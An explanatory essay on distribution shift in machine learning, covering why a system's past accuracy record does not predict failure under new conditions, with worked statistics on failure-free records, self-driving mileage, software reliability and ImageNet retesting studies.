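# Distribution shift: why an AI system's accurate record does not show when it will start to fail

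## What distribution shift is and what an accuracy figure measures

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested an AI system and the cases it now receives. In statistics, a distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of input, and each correct answer to it, occurs. A spam filter built on one company's email receives a different distribution when a hospital installs it. The distribution may also change at the original company, since its mail will look different in three years. Much of the literature calls this "dataset shift", a name that *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) traced to the first book on the subject.

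People decide whether to rely on a system largely by its record, such as getting 99.9% of cases right last year. That figure is an average over last year's cases. When the cases change, the system can become less accurate, and last year's figure won't show it.

### How developers arrive at the figure

The developers of a spam filter collect tens of thousands of messages, and people mark each one as spam or legitimate. This mark, called the label, is the correct answer against which the developers will score the filter. The filter itself, called the model, is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes in a description of a message (its words, sender and links) and outputs a verdict. During training, a program compares the model's verdicts on the collected messages with the labels and adjusts the numbers to make mismatches rarer. The model's rule for identifying spam comes from this process,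 not from a definition someone wrote.

A low error on the training messages is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam. One has memorised every answer from past papers and scores 100% on repeated questions, but may be unable to answer new ones. The other has learned the patterns and scores about 90% on both. Modern neural networks have enough adjustable numbers to memorise their training data, even when the labels are random, so you can't tell from a good training score whether a network has memorised answers or learned patterns.

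Developers therefore set aside a random portion of the messages, keep it out of the fitting, and run the finished filter on it. The share of wrong verdicts on this held-out test gives the accuracy figure they publish. Ideally they run the test once, but in practice teams reuse it repeatedly. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* warns that if twenty models are tried on one test set, at least one may score well by luck. The usual remedy is to choose between models using a third portion, the validation set.

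The held-out error is an estimate of something that nobody can observe directly, namely the error over everything the distribution could produce. Write x for an input, y for its correct answer, f(x) for the filter's verdict, and p(x, y) for how often that input and that answer occur together. Then

error = sum over all pairs (x, y) of p(x, y) × [1 if f(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0]

Each kind of message affects the accuracy figure in proportion to how often it occurs. If invoices in Portuguese make up one message in ten thousand, the filter could get every one of them wrong and lose a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. If they never occur, the filter's handling of them has no effect on the figure.

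More test cases make the error estimate more precise. By the textbook's arithmetic, 10,000 cases are enough to put the measured error within one percentage point of the true error with 95% confidence, or about 15,000 under a stricter bound that does not rely on large-sample approximations. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. But the estimate applies only to the distribution the test cases came from. If a million more test messages include no Portuguese invoices, the error on Portuguese invoices remains as unknown as before.

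### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

Using a system's test accuracy to predict its accuracy in later use assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that knowing one case doesn't help predict the next. Identically distributed means that every case in training, testing and later use comes from the same distribution p(x, y).

If the test messages are independent, ten thousand of them count as ten thousand pieces of evidence. If they are all copies of fifty mass mailings, the real sample is closer to fifty. If the test messages also come from the same distribution as the messages the filter receives in use, the average from the test carries over to use. When both conditions hold, developers can count errors without needing a theory of what spam is or how the filter works. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, calls this the beauty of the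 method and credits it with much of the progress in machine learning. *Dive into Deep Learning* concludes that without these assumptions, or others in their place, nothing follows about performance on new cases.

A held-out test cannot check the assumption it depends on. A random split makes the test messages resemble the training messages, but it has no bearing on whether next year's messages will. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes same-distribution testing as "arguably the core assumption underlying machine learning", and adds that it is often hard to argue that a newly collected test set meets this assumption, because researchers usually lack a precise definition of the distribution. In Nickel's terms, we infer a model's error in use from a test rather than measure it.

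On this account, the inference is sound when developers control the sampling and draw test cases from the population they care about. Many large data sets now consist of whatever a website or platform happens to produce. Film ratings, for instance, are concentrated on popular films that a recommender system has already shown to people. Nickel proves that, without strong prior assumptions about the world, no test using data of this sort can validly estimate the error for the vast majority of the system. The result depends a good deal on giving every possible pairing of user and film equal weight. The task is easier for a service that needs estimates only for films its users are likely to come across. Still, the proof shows that test data can differ from the target population on the first day of use, before anything in the world has changed.

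In *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards agency NIST makes a related distinction for language models. Benchmark accuracy is the score on one fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is the expected score across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the larger margin of error, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark.

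### Covariate, label and concept shift

Any joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how often input x turns up, and p(y|x) is how often y is the correct answer when the input is x. We can also split the joint distribution p(x, y) into p(y) p(x|y), where p(y) is how often y is the correct answer overall and p(x|y) is how often the input is x when the correct answer is y. Each of the standard kinds of shift changes one factor of a split and leaves the other unchanged.

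In a covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), p(x), changes, but p(y|x) stays the same. The company with the spam filter opens an office in Lisbon, and a fifth of its mail is now in Portuguese. The standard for what counts as spam hasn't changed, but the filter now has to classify messages of a kind that was rare or absent in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

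In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI* supposes that a spam filter's training collection was half spam but only 10% of real email is. Each kind of mail looks the same as before, but the proportions differ. If the filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate mail, it errs on 6% of messages in the training mix and only 2.8% of real mail, so its accuracy improves. However, the share of flagged messages that are legitimate rises from one in 46 to one in six, so a user who lets the filter delete whatever it flags is worse off. This happens because a label shift also changes p(y|x), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains. Even though the definition of spam is the same, a message with even odds of being spam in the training collection has only a 10% chance of being spam in real mail.

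In a concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, so p(y|x) changes while p(x), in the standard definition, stays the same. For example, the company decides that marketing newsletters, which its staff used to accept, now count as spam. The same newsletters arrive in the same numbers, but classifying them as legitimate is now wrong. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* lists diagnostic criteria for mental illness, job titles, and the names for soft drinks in different parts of the United States as real examples. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three to deal with. It is also the hardest to notice, because the inputs may look the same as before.

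The kind of distribution shift to expect depends partly on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. Diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic changes the mix of diagnoses but not the symptoms of each disease. This change is best described as label shift.

Researchers still use these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper with two conflicting definitions of covariate shift, and another that defined it as a change in p(y|x), which most researchers would call concept shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the answers while the distribution of inputs stays the same. But if the proportions of the answers change and those of the inputs do not, p(y|x) must have changed, which is concept shift under the definitions above. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the usual scheme to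 newer systems called foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

### What a share of new cases does to the error

Suppose that a share w of the cases a system now meets are of a new kind, and that the rest are as before. Then

overall error = (1 − w) e_old + w e_new

where e_old is the error rate on the old kinds of case and e_new the error rate on the new kind. This follows from the error being an average: sort the cases into two groups, take the error rate in each, and weight each rate by the size of its group. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the general form under the name sub-population shift, in which a distribution is a weighted sum of any number of components and only the weights change.

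Suppose a mail filter has a record of 0.1% error, but a fifth of its mail is now of a new kind, on which it does no better than a coin toss. With w = 20%, e_old = 0.1% and e_new = 50%, the overall error is 0.08% + 10%, or about 10%. That is a hundredfold rise, and nearly all of it comes from errors on the new mail, which the record did not measure. A long record gives a precise estimate of e_old but puts no limit on e_new, so with a fifth of the mail new, the overall error could be anywhere from 0.08% to 20.08%. Even if only one case in 500 is new, a 50% error rate on new cases roughly doubles the overall error.

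The formula assumes that the filter is as accurate as before on the old cases. It also works for a concept shift if you count every case whose correct answer has changed as "new". If the filter used to get those cases right, e_new is close to 100%.

The result is again an average, so it can hide which people the errors affect. With w at 1% in the example, the overall error is only 0.6%, but half of the verdicts in that 1% are wrong, and those errors may all affect one group of people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a method that splits the average change in performance into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to changed outcomes, then checks whether either part hides a subgroup with a large decline. An expert must first decide the smallest subgroup and the smallest decline worth looking for.

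### New inputs, and familiar inputs in new proportions

A kind of case that seems new after a shift may already be in the record. Suppose a log of 100,000 messages contains 100 errors, which is again a rate of 0.1%. The filter got 50 of the 100 Portuguese messages wrong, and the other 50 errors were spread among the remaining 99,900 messages. When the Lisbon office opens and Portuguese rises to a fifth of the mail, the error rate rises to about 10%. Anyone who had sorted the old errors by language could have worked that out in advance. If the log had contained no Portuguese, sorting the errors would not have helped, and someone would have had to test the filter on Portuguese mail before using it on such mail.

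Real shifts usually mix these situations with some concept shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. The model was right 70% of the time in West Virginia and 61% of the time in Maryland. Their method divides such a drop among three possible causes. Maryland may have more people of the types that were already hard to predict in West Virginia; people of the same type may have different chances of having a job in the two states; or Maryland may have people of types that West Virginia rarely or never had. Developers can address the first cause by giving the hard cases more weight in training, the second by collecting fresh labels or better input variables, and the third by surveying the missing groups.

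Concept shift, a change in the correct answer to an input, is ordinarily defined only for inputs that occur both before and after the shift. Cai and colleagues therefore compare answers only over the types of people found in both states. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) handles inputs outside the old range by matching old inputs with new ones to minimize the total distance between them, then comparing the answers within each pair.

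### Gradual, sudden and recurring shifts

How fast a shift arrives is mostly separate from what kind of shift it is, as the University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes point out. In the formula, w can rise gradually, jump, or rise and fall. It rises gradually when a traffic camera's lens wears and its pictures slowly blur, and it jumps when the Lisbon office opens on a Monday. It rises and falls with the seasons for a shop's recommender that works well all winter and then, in an example from Dive into Deep Learning, keeps suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas. A record of several full years already includes a shift that recurs every year, but a record of one good winter does not.

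Sudden shifts are the hardest to see in a running total. Suppose the filter handles a million messages at a 0.1% error rate and then 10,000 at 10%. Its lifetime accuracy is still 99.8%, even though it now gets one message in ten wrong.

Sometimes using the system causes the shift. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, applicants start wearing Oxfords without becoming more creditworthy, and the pattern that made the model accurate disappears. Spammers similarly rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

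For each system whose conditions changed, it is useful to ask what its record showed beforehand, what changed, who could have known, and when. The answers show which failures somebody could have worked out from the existing log and which only a test under the new conditions would have revealed.

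## What a failure-free record proves: the test-mileage calculation

The best record a system can have is one with no failures. Self-driving cars are a useful example because deaths are easy to count, and people have long argued about how many miles without a death would be enough to show that the cars are safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that it would take about 275 million miles. The same arithmetic applies to any failure-free record, including a mail filter's.

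### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. When p is large and the record is long, this chance is tiny, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

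(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a filter handles 10,000 messages without a mistake, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3 in 10,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 300 times without a certain complication can rule out only complication rates above 1%.

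The bound 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be zero. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what people knew about the system before the trials, so "95% confidence" does not mean that this probability is 95%.

### From 3/n to 275 million miles

For cars, a trial is a mile. US traffic killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock write the chance of getting through a mile without a failure as R and the confidence level as C, so that C = 1 − R^n. Solving for the number of miles gives

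n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Human drivers average 92 million miles per death, but a fleet that covers 92 million miles without a death has not been shown to be as safe as they are. A fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would still have about one chance in seven of covering that distance without a death. At 275 million miles, its chance would be about one in 400.

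Safe cars can also fail the test. A fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing, and a fleet ten times safer fails about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also worked out the mileage for fleets that do have fatal crashes. If the cars are 20% safer than people, showing it with 95% confidence takes about 5 billion miles, and even a test of that length would fail to detect the improvement half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

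When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death. By the 3/n rule, that record was consistent with a fatality rate up to about 200 times that of human drivers.

### What the calculation assumes

The test miles must be a fair sample of later driving, though they need not all be equally dangerous. If one mile in a thousand of later driving includes an icy junction, about one in a thousand test miles should too. The car must also stay the same. Strictly, a software update starts a new record unless someone can show that it made nothing worse.

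The assumption that failures are independent from one mile to the next is also doubtful, because a fault that appears in fog may appear on every mile of a foggy morning. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider the assumption a tolerable approximation when failures are rare.

Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as known and fixed, though they acknowledge that it is neither. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matches today's drivers may not match drivers ten years from now. The rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and raise the mileage a test needs.

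The website Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes changes the result only slightly, to 291 million miles.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, defends the calculation even though its assumptions rarely hold. It argues that if a safety claim lacks enough evidence even on the assumption that nothing changes, it also lacks enough in real traffic. This seems right to us, and it makes 275 million miles a minimum.

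### Kinds of case missing from the record

The bound applies only to the mix of cases that the record sampled. Suppose a system fails on every case of one kind, which makes up 1 in 100,000 cases, and on nothing else. The chance that 10,000 trials include none of these cases is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. The system's true error rate is 1 in 100,000, so the bound of 3 in 10,000 is correct. If conditions shift and these cases come to make up 1 in 100, the error rate rises to 1%, more than thirty times the bound.

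Running more trials helps, but slowly. It takes about 300,000 trials to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case, and one success is weak evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate on these cases is below 1% takes 300 of them without a failure, or about 30 million trials at their natural frequency. Developers can instead stage 300 examples on a test track or in simulation, but only if someone has thought of that kind of case and can describe it in advance.

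Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to use a failure rate measured in one environment to predict the rate in a different one.

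One remedy is to keep a separate record for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) does for machine-learning components in safety-related systems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls such a situation an operational slice. Its example is dry daytime city driving at a junction with traffic lights, within a narrow range of speeds, on one version of the software. But dividing the record this way leaves less data for each slice. If a million trials without a failure are spread evenly over 1,000 slices, each slice has 1,000 trials, and the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000 rather than 3 in a million.

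Slicing also requires detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. If the log counts failures without separating needless interventions from missed hazards, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. When the monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to work out afterward whether the braking was necessary.

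### How often conditions change

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate under present conditions doesn't show how long those conditions will last. A filter that handles a million messages a day handles more than a billion in three years. If it makes no mistakes, its error rate under those conditions is below about 3 in a billion. But the same three years provide only 1,095 daily trials for estimating how often conditions change.

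Suppose that conditions have a fixed probability r of shifting on any given day, and that none of the 1,095 days brought a shift. The 3/n rule puts r below 3/1,095, or about 0.27% a day. This sounds small, but at that rate the chance of at least one shift in the next year is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)^365 ≈ 63%

After three years without a shift, the chance of one next year could be anywhere from zero to 63%, at 95% confidence, so the record does not rule out that a shift is more likely than not. The upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), where 1/3 is the length of next year divided by the length of the record. Counting in hours or weeks gives the same result because the ratio does not change. To lower the limit to 5%, the operator would need 58 years without a shift.

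Handling more cases per day doesn't help. A hundred cars could drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in 12.5 years, and 100,000 cars could do it in less than five days. The formula gives the same result for both tests, even though the larger fleet would have driven through less than a week of weather and roadworks. Spreading the cars over many cities samples more conditions, but it doesn't show how often something changes in all of them at once.

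The calculation also presumes that somebody would have noticed a shift, which can take a while.

### Whether a long record should reassure

If r is a known constant, the length of the record makes no difference. Suppose that s days have passed without a shift. The chance of t more such days is

(1 − r)^(s + t) / (1 − r)^s = (1 − r)^t

and s has dropped out. At 0.27% a day the expected wait is about a year, whether the last shift was yesterday or ten years ago.

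In practice nobody knows r, and then a long record does count for something. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic treatment in the 18th century, now known as the rule of succession. It starts by treating every value of an unknown probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates after each trial. After n successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial also succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

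If each day without a shift counts as a success, then after three years (1,095 days) without one, the chance of a shift tomorrow is 1 in 1,097. The chance of another year without a shift is 1,096/1,461, or 75%, so the chance of a shift within that year is 25%. After thirty years without a shift, the chance of one in the next year falls to about 3%.

These results are compatible because r stays constant in both calculations. With Laplace's rule, only our estimate of r falls as the quiet days add up. A long record is reassuring because it is evidence that r was low all along. If r has recently risen, say because the company now opens a foreign office every few months, the old quiet years are poor evidence about next year.

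The 25% also depends on the starting assumption, or prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that when an event has not yet happened, different "noninformative" priors, which are meant to express ignorance, can give conflicting answers. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 13% where Laplace's gives 25%. The article recommends using whatever one actually knows. Laplace made a similar point about his best-known example. After 5,000 years of sunrises, his rule gives odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he added that anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident than that. Such knowledge can also justify less confidence. An operator who knows that the cameras will be replaced in March should not be very reassured by three years without a failure.

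### The argument from aircraft software, and a Bayesian reply

Engineers met the same difficulty when computers began to fly aircraft. US aviation guidance sets a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system over 30 years, so the target is not excessive.

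Very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

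They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, fixing the first six bugs had cut the probability of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but when researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independent versions would have.

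All of this assumes a constant chance of failure per input. Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that if the chance changed, even more testing would be needed.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation that assumes almost no prior knowledge of the failure rate. After a time t0 without failure, the chance of surviving a further time t is then t0/(t0 + t). A system therefore needs a billion hours without failure to have a 50% chance of surviving a billion more. A stronger conclusion requires a stronger prior belief that the system is reliable. In one of their examples, an observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the software has a 50% chance of running for a million. The observer must have already put that chance at 46% before the test began.

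Regulators have responded in different ways. Western aviation authorities check that developers followed good practice and do not ask for a statistical demonstration. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s prohibited assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also describes very high reliability as hard to demonstrate that way.

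Bishop and colleagues, one of whom is the same Strigini, reply that before a car's first trip, operators only need to be confident that it will be safe for the next period of operation, not for its whole lifetime. That period will supply further evidence if all goes well. Companies also have some reason to trust a car when they put it on the road, because they have already tested it.

Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to supply only the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never fail through its own design. It then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose this prior confidence is 90%, and the future period will have five times as much operation as the past one. The worst case for the other 10% is a fault rare enough to have caused no failure so far, but common enough to cause one soon. According to the formula, this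 fault had about a 69% chance of causing no failure in the past period. The clean record then lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to about 7%. A faulty system would have an 84% chance of failing in the coming period, so the overall risk is about 6%, and confidence in a clean future period is 94%. For the same period, Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would have only 17% confidence.

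Most of that 94% comes from the assessor's 90% prior confidence. To be 95% confident about a future period with a fifth as much operation as the past one, the assessor needs a prior confidence of only 50%. An equal period requires 82%, and one a hundred times as long requires 95%, so the record then adds almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues also cite an analysis in which an assessor who can justify 90% confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

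They think zero faults is plausible for a simple automatic brake on a vehicle in a mine or factory. For cars in city traffic, they suggest starting from a very small failure probability instead of zero. Assessments made before a system goes into operation have been badly wrong in the past. According to Bishop and colleagues, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. In a later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), the same three authors add the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

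We find the reply persuasive about the error rate under fixed conditions, but it does not show how long conditions will stay fixed. Bishop and colleagues make clear that their formulas are certain to hold only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. Summer driving is not a valid sample of winter driving, and a single test car cannot sample every region where a future fleet will drive. One could apply the same calculation to the number of days without a shift, starting from the probability that conditions will never change. The operator of a crane in a closed factory might be able to defend a high value for that probability, but the operator of a spam filter could not, because spammers adapt.

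### Which shifts an operator can foresee

Operators can sometimes tell when a system's accuracy might end, because many shifts have a known date. Winter comes every year, so a record of several years already includes it. The operator chooses when to move a system to a new site. The company with the Lisbon office knew the opening day in advance, so it had time to test the filter on Portuguese mail. When a supplier announces new camera software, the operator can often run old test scenes through it before the switch.

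Other shifts have no known date but happen often enough to estimate their rate. If spammers changed tactics 12 times in three years, the estimated rate is about four changes a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly two to seven. At four a year, the chance of another change in the next month is about 28%. The operator can't predict which week it will come, but can use the rate to decide how often to collect fresh labels.

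Operators cannot foresee a change that has never happened before and that nobody has told them about, such as a supplier replacing a sensor without notice or a new disease appearing. Three years without a particular change are compatible with any rate from never to about once a year. Operators also cannot add up the chances of all such changes, because nobody has a complete list of them. The changes may still be likely as a group. If a hundred independent changes each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will happen that year.

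Unprecedented changes can still be counted as a group, even if no two are alike. An operator whose system has encountered three in ten years has reason to expect more at roughly that pace, but can't say what the next one will be or test the system on it in advance.

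## Image classifiers retested on new photographs

A system's past record doesn't show its error rate on new kinds of cases, but researchers can collect such cases and test existing systems on them. They have done this most thoroughly with image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. Hundreds of these programs are public, and many were trained on the same collection, ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for testing. By 2019, research groups had been competing on those 50,000 photographs for almost ten years.

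### A new ImageNet test set made the old way

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. They took candidate pictures from the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, and from about the same years. Then they paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to repeat the original labelling task, which was to select the pictures in a grid of 48 that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers judged each picture. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures. The team also made a new 2,000-picture test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories.

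Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best ImageNet model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Drops ranged from 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and from 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. When an answer counted as right if the correct category was among the model's five best guesses, the best model still fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

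These drops are too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the best model's accuracy was 82.5% to 83.2% on the original test and 71.3% to 73.1% on the new one. The newest models tended to lose slightly less accuracy than older ones. If years of adjustment to the same test pictures had overfitted the models to those pictures, the newest should have lost the most, because they followed the most adjustment. Each additional point on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the figure for CIFAR-10 was about 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

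The researchers' leading explanation for the drop is a distribution shift that they failed to avoid. They found a likely source in how often workers selected each picture. They built three test sets from one pool of Flickr candidates, all with correct labels. Workers had selected the pictures in the first set 93% of the time on average, and models scored 2.1 points higher on it than on the original test. In the second set the average was 85%, and models scored 3.2 points lower. The 11.8-point average drop came from the third set, which had an average of 73% and which the team had matched as closely as it could to the original pictures. The choice of which correctly labelled pictures to include therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. People don't seem to have the same trouble, since average human accuracy hardly differed between the old and new CIFAR-10 pictures.

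### ObjectNet: unusual angles and backgrounds

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) deliberately changed the conditions in *ObjectNet*. Photographs shared online tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong, and a classifier can learn to depend on these patterns. The team therefore hired workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A program randomly chose the room from four options, the camera angle from three and the object's rotation from 50, and an animated box on the worker's phone showed how to hold the object. Of 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers, the team kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object.

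ImageNet includes 113 of the kinds of objects in ObjectNet, so existing classifiers could be tested on them without further training. Six leading models from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Newer models did better than older ones, but the gap remained large.

It is open to dispute how much of the drop comes from the odd angles. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises Barbu and colleagues for giving the classifiers whole scenes instead of cutting out the object. If a photograph of a teapot also shows a toaster, a classifier that answers "toaster" is marked wrong. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and many of the backgrounds as fairly bare. *Objaverse* (2022) tested classifiers on three-dimensional models of objects, each rendered from 12 random orientations on a plain, uncluttered background. Classifiers could often name an object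 from at least one of the 12 views but still fail on a view picked at random. Unusual orientations alone can therefore cause a large drop, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop on ObjectNet they caused.

These figures are now out of date, and training on broader data had already reduced the gap by 2020. That year, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested two kinds of classifier in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. ResNet-50, a standard network trained only on ImageNet, scored 75.9% on ImageNet and 25.9% on ObjectNet, a gap of 50 points. BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million other pictures, scored 86.2% and 52.0%, a gap of 34 points. Stronger models also seem to depend less on the scene around an object. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), replacing the background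 with plain grey lowered the scores of most models but raised those of the best.

A good score is harder to interpret when the model was trained on very broad data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) that data sets gathered from the whole web cover so many kinds of picture that a test intended to be out-of-distribution may no longer be. If the test includes tilted teapots, the score is still useful to an operator who only needs to classify those, even if the model saw them in training. But it is weaker evidence about conditions that appear in neither the training data nor the test.

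### Accuracy on the line

The drops are large but follow a regular pattern, and this is the best evidence that past accuracy does predict accuracy under new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on pictures from its training distribution and from a shifted one. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted pictures against its accuracy on the others. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

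To get the straightest line, they first rescaled each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The rescaling stretches the ends of the range, where accuracies would otherwise bunch up against 0% or 100%. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = u × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + v

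with one slope u and one offset v for all models.

The ImageNetV2 results show how well this works. We can draw the line through only two models, the best one and AlexNet, which gives u = 0.94 and v = −0.30, and use it to predict the others:

| Model | Original test | New test, predicted | New test, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (the best) | 82.9% | sets the line | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
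| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | sets the line | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The prediction is only about a percentage point off even for Fisher vectors, a method from before the era of deep networks. The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to the unscaled accuracies would have predicted an accuracy of about 19% for this method.

Across 219 ImageNet models, Miller and colleagues found that the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on ImageNetV2 (an R² of 0.996). The pattern also held for shifts that had occurred in real use. For 162 models trained to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, R² was 0.984. This test counted only the region of the world where each model did worst. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, R² was 0.88 for models first trained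 on ImageNet, but only 0.54 for models without that training.

On the shifts with a precise line, the kind of model made little difference. Nearest-neighbour methods, which look up the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as modern networks. More training data, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Earlier training on other data sometimes lifted models above the line, which makes the line a useful baseline. A technique claimed to make models more robust should also lift them above it, since raising ordinary accuracy alone only moves a model along the line.

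If the coming shift is of the kind that produces a line, an operator can do well by picking the model with the best held-out accuracy, without any data from the new conditions. Forecasting the accuracy itself is harder, because each shift has its own u and v. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on ImageNet and about 26% on ObjectNet, while models with similar ImageNet scores get about 64% on ImageNetV2. To estimate the line, someone has to label cases from the new conditions and score at least two models on them. The operator can then use the line to estimate e_new, the error rate on the new kind of case, for every other model.

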